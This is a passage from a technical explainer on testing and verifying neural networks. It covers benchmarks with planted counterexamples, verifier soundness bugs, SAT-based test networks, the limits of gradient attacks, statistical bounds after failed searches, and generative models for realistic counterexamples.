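The network must also give the correct label wherever an attack is likely to search. In each round of training, PGD attacks every box with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and the network learns the correct label for the inputs that PGD found. Learning these inputs often made the network mislabel those from earlier rounds, so the researchers trained on the attack inputs from the last 300 rounds together. In a test on four versions of one convolutional network, keeping only one or ten rounds hid no violations.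 Keeping 300 rounds hid an average of between 5.8 and 10 out of ten violations, but at most 1.2 without the special penalty.

After training, all 260 planted points were real counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues then ran a much stronger PGD attack, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, as well as AutoAttack, which combines several methods. These attacks found violations in 54 of the 260 boxes with a planted counterexample, and the researchers removed those boxes, leaving 206. The attacks found no violations in the 260 boxes without a planted counterexample.

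The surviving violations occupy tiny pockets. On one network with 25 inputs and an ε of 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average only 0.00026 away from a violation. If a pocket extends that far in every direction, it fills about (0.00026/0.5)²⁵, or 10⁻⁸², of the box, so random testing would practically never hit it.

A violation can be hidden from one attack and not from another, even when both use PGD. On one network, the attack built into α,β-CROWN found between 56% and 67% of the supposedly hidden violations, depending on its random starting points.

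### Wrong proofs

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the benchmark, with a limit of 100 seconds per property. PyRAT made no errors, but the other three each marked some violated properties as proved.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were each wrong on up to ten properties, all for networks with an average-pooling layer. Such a layer slides a window across the data and outputs the average of the values inside it. Both verifiers use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

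Agreement between verifiers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. These two would have agreed on the same wrong results, and only a counterexample could show the error.

The 2023 version of Marabou made 29 errors, 19 of them on vision transformers. Its developers suspect a fault in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version made no errors, but it didn't support vision transformers.

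The researchers also deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug made the verifier randomly discard some of the new subproblems in each round of branch and bound. On four networks, the first wrong proof appeared only when the verifier discarded 38 to 45% of them. Zhou and colleagues count this as a success for the benchmark, but it also means that a verifier could lose a third of its subproblems without the benchmark detecting it. This is probably because each split creates two subproblems, so losing a third still leaves an average of 1.33 per split, and the list can keep growing until time runs out. A verifier that runs out of time gives no verdict, so the benchmark can't reveal the bug.

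### The 2026 version

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues used a version of SoundnessBench in which every property had a counterexample, so any "holds" verdict exposed a bug. The 2026 version has 60 properties for two networks, and some of the properties hold. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Violated | Holds | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
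| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

The errors can be wrong "holds" verdicts or faulty counterexamples, because the published totals combine the two.

SuperSimple's PGD attack missed all of the violations, but the benchmark was designed to make it miss them, so this result is weak evidence of how often PGD fails on ordinary networks. Training a network against PGD isn't enough to hide its violations. The safeNLP networks were also trained against PGD, and SuperSimple still found every violation in them.

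The two strongest verifiers probably found most of the planted violations through branch and bound. If part of the box contains a violation, the lowest score there is negative, and so is any correct lower bound. A sound verifier therefore can't discard that part, even if the network's gradients don't lead to the violation. It has to keep splitting until it finds the counterexample or runs out of time. n2v found 14 violations without proving any properties, so it may have found them with its own PGD attack.

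### Turning a formula into a network

SAT ReLU takes its answers from logic. Each variable in a formula is either true (1) or false (0), and the formula consists of clauses that must all be true. For example:

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)

The first two clauses can both be true only if x₁ is true, and the third then requires x₂ to be false. The formula is satisfiable, and its only solution is (1, 0).

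The network has one ReLU unit for each clause, which returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

- ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these units. It equals 1 at a solution and is 0 or less at every other combination of zeros and ones.

But the network also accepts fractions, and (0.5, 0.5) gives y₁ = 1 without being a solution. A second output, y₂, therefore sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs. Each term is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so y₂ is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. A counterexample must have y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

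| Input | y₁ | y₂ | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | no |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | no |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | no |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | no |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.2 | no |

Katz and colleagues had used a similar construction in the Reluplex paper to show how hard verification is. Manino and colleagues point out that its test for whether an input is 0 or 1 does not work, because every number between 0 and 1 also passes. Setting every input to 0.5 would therefore count as a "solution" to any formula with three variables per clause, even an unsatisfiable one.

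To generate a satisfiable formula, Manino and colleagues choose a solution and add random clauses that it satisfies. For an unsatisfiable one, they start from the contradiction "x₁ and not x₁", then repeatedly replace a clause C with the equivalent "(C or xₖ) and (C or not xₖ)". Two such steps produce the three clauses above plus a fourth, (not x₁ or x₂). The fourth clause rules out (1, 0), so the network built from all four has no counterexample.

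### Why direction helps so little at a corner

In the three-clause example, the only violation is a single point, so uniform random testing has essentially no chance of finding it, because it would have to draw exactly 1 and exactly 0.

A gradient attack needs a nonzero gradient to move. Under DNNF's method, the attack's goal would be to reduce the sum of the two shortfalls, (1 − y₁) + y₂, to zero. At (0.3, 0.2), each shortfall is 0.5. Raising either input by 0.01 lowers the first shortfall by 0.01 and raises the second by the same amount. The sum doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays where it is.

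The attack succeeds when it starts from (0.7, 0.2). The gradient alternately raises x₁ and lowers x₂, and the projection step stops them at exactly 1 and 0. With small steps, the attack succeeds from about a quarter of the box, where the nearest corner is already the solution. If it also had to start nearest the solution in a problem with 20 variables and one solution, only about one start in a million would succeed. The success rate on larger formulas can be higher than this, because several false clauses may share a variable and together push it towards the other value.

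FFN's cuts can easily remove the only violation, at (1, 0). Suppose FFN tries to maximise y₁, which is highest along the line from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). Its best point might be (0.7, 0.3), while a worse point has x₁ = 0.8. A cut based on these two points lowers the upper limit of x₁ to somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8, which excludes the violation. The violation survives only if no cut lowers the upper limit of x₁ or raises the lower limit of x₂.

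Testing only corners helps, and SobolBox does this by rounding its samples. A random corner makes a three-variable clause true with probability 7/8, so roughly (7/8)ᶜ of the corners satisfy c clauses. That is about 7% of corners for 20 clauses and fewer than two in a million for 100. The competition's formulas have up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, so rounding random points can solve only the easier ones. SobolBox therefore continues with an optimiser designed for discrete values.

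### Results on 100 formulas

The 2026 competition included 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas:

| Tool | Violations found | Proofs | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Bright, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck | 50 each | 50 each | 0 |
| CORA | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 39 | 0 |
| ACT | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 50 each | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 34 | 31 | 14 |
| nnenum | 28 | 3 | 0 |
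| Agate | 0 | 1 | 42 |

Eight tools found every violation, but three of them could prove almost nothing. NNV, for example, correctly found no counterexample for any of the unsatisfiable formulas, but only someone who already knew the answers could tell that it was correct. SobolBox never reports "holds" when it searches corners, because its developer accepts that such a search cannot prove that a property holds.

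PGD did better than the two-variable example suggests. If SuperSimple's 14 errors were all near misses on satisfiable formulas, its attack got close to a solution on 48 of the 50. The competition's tolerance for output errors also helped, because an input could earn full points if its distances from 0 or 1 added up to at most 0.0001.

Manino and colleagues included 96 networks of this kind in a set of 912 test programs for software verifiers, which analyse a network's code instead of an idealised function. On average, eight leading verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong.

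Their tests also show how running the code can refute a property that is true in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller output, 0.93749994.

### What a failed search rules out

After N random draws without a violation, a tester can say with 95% confidence that violations fill less than about 3/N of the box. This calculation requires every draw to have the same chance of hitting a violation, regardless of earlier results. A directed search doesn't meet this requirement because it uses earlier results to decide where to look next.

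Suppose FFN tries 10,000 inputs on a collision-avoidance network without restarting and finds no violations. Only the first 150 points came from the whole box, so the search supports an upper limit of 3/150, or 2%, on the share of the box that violations fill. The other 9,850 points came from smaller boxes that may have excluded every violation, so they don't justify lowering the limit to 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the smaller boxes did exclude every violation, even a million more points from them would provide no information about the rest of the box.

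A directed search can keep part of random testing's guarantee by continuing to sample the whole box. RACOS draws 5% of its points this way, so each draw finds a violation with probability at least 0.05p, where p is the violating share of the box. After 10,000 failures, p is below about 3/(0.05 × 10,000), or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. This limit is 20 times weaker than the one from random testing, but it holds however badly the directed part of the search went. The search through learned automata is similarly protected because it bases its "property satisfied" verdict on a new random sample.

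In PGD, only the random restarts are independent trials. The strong attack on SoundnessBench took up to five million steps in each box but had only 1,000 restarts. Its failure shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of starting points lead this attack to a violation. That can be more informative than 1,000 random tests, since PGD may reach one small violation from a large surrounding area. But the bound applies only to this attack's success rate and doesn't rule out a violation, and each of the 206 boxes that the researchers kept did contain one.

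To estimate the chance that a violation remains, we also need to know how common violations are and how often the search finds them. If a share q of similar properties are violated and the search finds a share r of those violations, the chance of a violation after a failed search is

q(1 − r) / (q(1 − r) + 1 − q).

In the regular track of the 2026 competition, about 35% of the properties were violated and SuperSimple found 85% of the known violations. For a property picked at random from that set, a failed PGD search lowers the chance of a violation from 35% to about 7%. On SoundnessBench, at least 75% of the properties were violated and the same attack found none of the violations, so its failure leaves the chance at 75% or more.

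## Violations on unrealistic inputs

A counterexample can violate the stated property and still be an input the system will never receive. PGD found violations of all ten DroNet properties, but those properties cover every image the network can accept. The images it returned look like television static, which no working drone camera would produce. Engineers may waste effort trying to fix these violations.

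### Why the search returns noise

A square-root function can reject a negative number, but a neural network accepts any array of the right size. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that an animal classifier will name an animal even when given a picture of a car. Meaningful images make up only a tiny part of the input space.

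A rough calculation shows how tiny a share of the input space realistic images occupy. In a photograph, most neighbouring pixels have similar brightness. If a tester draws every pixel at random between 0 and 1, two neighbours differ by less than 0.1 only 19% of the time. A DroNet image contains 20,000 separate pairs of neighbours, and the chance that at least half of them differ by that little is less than one in 10²¹⁰⁰.

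Directing the search doesn't make the violations more realistic, because the score doesn't depend on whether an image looks like a photograph. Local robustness largely avoids this problem because every allowed image is close to a real one, but it only covers small changes to images someone has already collected.

### Putting a generative model in front of the network

*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) presents DFV, a method that searches only through images a generative model can produce. DFV mainly uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Training also pushes the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution, so the decoder can turn vectors drawn from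 that distribution into new images that resemble the training data.

DFV works as follows:

1. Train a VAE on the kind of images the network is meant to handle, and keep only the decoder M.
2. Connect the decoder to the input of the network N. The combined network computes N(M(z)), so its input is a latent vector z instead of an image.
3. Replace the box of allowed pixels with a box of latent vectors, in which each number lies between −c and c. The condition on the output stays the same. If the original property also restricts the images, M(z) has to meet that restriction.
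4. Run an ordinary falsifier or verifier on the combined network.
5. If it finds a violating z, run the decoder once and report the image M(z).

For DroNet, z has 512 numbers and the image has 40,000. PGD follows the gradient through both networks and changes only the 512 numbers, each of which can affect many pixels.

Placing a decoder before the network can remove a violation, as a toy example with two neighbouring pixels shows. The network computes 3x₁ − 2x₂, and the output must not exceed 2 when both pixels are between 0 and 1. The input (1, 0) violates this property because it gives 3. Suppose that the two pixels are equally bright in every training image, so the decoder learns to set both to 0.5 + 0.2z, with z between −2.5 and 2.5. The combined network then computes 0.5 + 0.2z, which is never more than 1, so a verifier can prove that the property holds for every image the decoder can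 produce.

### Fewer violations, but more recognisable images

Toledo and colleagues tested DFV on DroNet and on a small classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel clothing images. They checked the classifier against 20 properties about the order of its scores. One of them requires "sandal" to score higher than "shirt" whenever the network classifies an image as a sneaker.

A separate, larger VAE was trained to measure realism for the clothing images, and another for DroNet. The reference VAE for each compresses and rebuilds every counterexample 100 times, with some randomness each time. The realism score is the average similarity between the rebuilt images and the original, where 1 means identical. This score reflects realism because a VAE rebuilds images that resemble its training data much more accurately than noise.

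They ran four attacks and three verifiers on the clothing classifier, five times per property, but ran only PGD on DroNet. The table shows the results for PGD, except that the realism scores for clothing cover all seven tools. The GAN in the last row is a generative adversarial network, whose generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

| Network and model | Runs that found a violation | Realism score | Median time |
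|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, no model | 85 of 100 | median below 0.1 | about 1 s |
| Clothing, VAE | 71 of 100 | median above 0.6 | about 1 s |
| DroNet, no model | 50 of 50 | at most 0.11 | 321 s |
| DroNet, VAE | 28 of 50 | at least 0.42 | 146 s |
| DroNet, GAN | 9 of 50 | at least 0.42 | 259 s |

The model did not slow the search down. The DroNet searches look faster with a model, but the times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. The times also leave out failed searches and the time needed to train the model.

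The attacks returned noise without a model, but when they used one, many of the clothing counterexamples resembled boots, trousers or sandals, and the DroNet images contained roads, trees and horizons. For one clothing property, the tools found violations only with the model. Those images were also in the original box, so the searches through pixels had missed them.

The verifier nnenum also proved properties in 25 of its runs with the model, while no verifier proved any without it. These proofs cover very little, though, because the verifiers could only handle a tiny decoder with 24 hidden units, which described every piece of clothing with two numbers.

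The realism score has a weakness too, in that it probably measures how typical and easy to rebuild an image is, since counterexamples found with the model tended to score higher than the median real test image. Riccio and Tonella compared two similar VAE-based checks with human judgement. The checks agreed with people 78% of the time overall, but did badly on handwritten digits altered by the tool DeepXplore. Of the 75 altered images that people recognised as digits, one check rejected 65 and the other 60, mostly because the background wasn't completely black. Both checks accepted all 18 images that people had rejected.

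### What the model may leave out

Violations may drop because the generative model has excluded unrealistic inputs, or because it has excluded rare but real ones. In the toy example, a photograph with a sharp edge between the two pixels would be a real (1, 0) input, but the decoder can't produce it. The search would find no violations, and the proof would be correct for the decoder's outputs but misleading about real inputs.

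On DroNet, PGD found violations of six properties with the VAE and only two with the GAN. The GAN search therefore missed violations of at least four properties, either because the GAN can't produce the violating images or because PGD didn't reach them. GANs are prone to mode collapse, which *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) describes as learning only a limited subset of the features in the data. In that paper's tests, diffusion models, which are less prone to mode collapse, produced up to 80% more usable failures on complex images.

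The tester's choice of c also matters. With a clothing model that had eight latent numbers, PGD found 25 violations at c = 0.25 and 95 at c = 1.25. About two in a million random normal vectors fall inside the smaller box, and 15% fall inside the larger one. For the same c, the box contains a smaller share of random vectors as the latent vector gets longer. At c = 3, it contains 99.5% of those with two numbers but only 25% of those with 512.

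Increasing c moves the corners of the box farther out, and PGD tends to push numbers to their limits. A vector with all 512 numbers at 3 is three times as long as a typical one. The decoder was not trained on vectors like this and may return a strange image.

Toledo and colleagues argue that if the tools find violations of a property only without the model, those violations are probably unrealistic. This assumes that the model covers all realistic inputs, which they did not measure. They acknowledge that useful proofs need a faithful model and that this requires further study.

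Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, measured part of what their image generator leaves out. The generator produces runway images of 8 by 16 pixels from an aircraft's position, its heading and two latent variables, and a controller uses these images to steer the aircraft as it taxis. For each of 10,000 training images, they used a verification method to find the closest image that the generator can produce. The generator's recall is the share of training images that are within a chosen distance of their closest generated image.

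Recall was clearly lower for one version of the generator, which had collapsed to images of the gaps between the centreline dashes. With the better version, the team proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large set of starting states. They had to narrow the range of the latent numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced odd images near the ends of the original range, but this hardly changed the recall.

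Recall measures only how much of the collected image set a generator can produce. The training images all came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200 metres of one runway, so a generator with perfect recall could still leave out snow or darkness.

Later test generators try to balance realism and variety. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) pulls each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄ using w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄). On handwritten digits, lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the number of test images that people accepted from 11 to 20 out of 25, but the average difference between the accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. CIT4DNN, described in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), instead divides the latent space into parts and deliberately includes rare combinations. It still can't reach inputs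 that its generative model can't produce.

The verification competition also has a benchmark that includes an image generator. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that generate a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance. The search space has only five dimensions, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, but here the generator is part of the system being tested.

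### Counterexamples that an expert would reject

A counterexample that looks realistic may not show a mistake. Local robustness assumes that a small change never alters what an image shows, but if the original is a sloppy 0 that could also be a 6, the network may be right to call a slightly altered copy a 6.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) estimated how often α,β-CROWN's counterexamples are false positives, meaning that the tested network's answer is acceptable for that input. To judge which labels are acceptable, they replaced the human expert with other classifiers, nine for handwritten digits and 13 for CIFAR-10 images. A label counts as acceptable if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, choose it.

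By this test, 190 of 3,320 digit counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives. The paper's headline rates of 6.9% and 1.95% match the results for only one network and one value of ε per data set.

The researchers also checked the results for those two networks by hand. For the digits, the group of classifiers had flagged 48 of 695 counterexamples as false positives, but 13 were real mistakes, and it had missed 44 other false positives. The corrected total is 79, or 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%. The classifiers therefore caught fewer than half of the false positives.

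An image that yields a false positive may also have a genuine counterexample, because the verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds. Afzal and colleagues therefore changed the property to allow every label that the group accepted for the original image. If an image could be a 1 or a 7, the verifier had to find a change that made the network output something else. On the same digit network, the number of images with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682, and the verifier proved the other 13 robust. Only 22 of the remaining counterexamples were false positives. For most of the ambiguous images, the verifier had originally reported a false positive even though a genuine counterexample existed.

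### Properties stated in human concepts

*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes properties such as "if the sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". A network trained to recognise traffic signs has no output for "red", but its inner layers may represent the colour. A tester can train a small linear classifier on labelled examples to read "red" from one of those layers, without changing the network.

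A counterexample is an image for which the network detects "red" and "octagonal" but not "stop sign". If the three outputs are r, o and s, each between 0 and 1, one possible score for a violation is r × o × (1 − s), which an ordinary gradient attack can try to raise. Suppose s falls to 0.1, which would count as a success in a standard attack. If r is 0.9 and o is 0.8, the score is 0.65, but if the attack has also removed the red, so that r is 0.1, the score is only 0.07.

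Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that standard attacks are a special case of their method, and that adding concepts can never enlarge the set of outputs that count as violations. They also expect the method to narrow the search in practice, need little computation and produce counterexamples that are especially useful for retraining, but they only outline experiments and report no results. Violations could be harder to find if the set is smaller. Concepts also don't guarantee realistic inputs, since an attack may fool the "red" detector instead of exposing faulty logic.

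In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) did test properties stated in words, but with a different method. One property is that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is in the same lane and less than 10 metres ahead. For each property, they trained an image generator on pictures that meet the "if" part, generated 1,000 new images and checked the network's outputs. The property determines which images the generator makes, but earlier results do not influence later tests.

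This method can target rare inputs as long as the data contain some examples. The properties for digits and faces used combinations found in less than 1% of the images, such as a very thick 7. Across digits, faces and driving, the tests found failures for 17 of 19 properties.

Some of those failures were false positives. The paper reports a false positive rate below 11.5%, but this is a share of all tests, including those that passed. One property required the car to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. All 30 failures that the researchers examined had a vehicle within that distance, so the property did not apply. After they removed images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training data, only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and the property did not apply to that image either.
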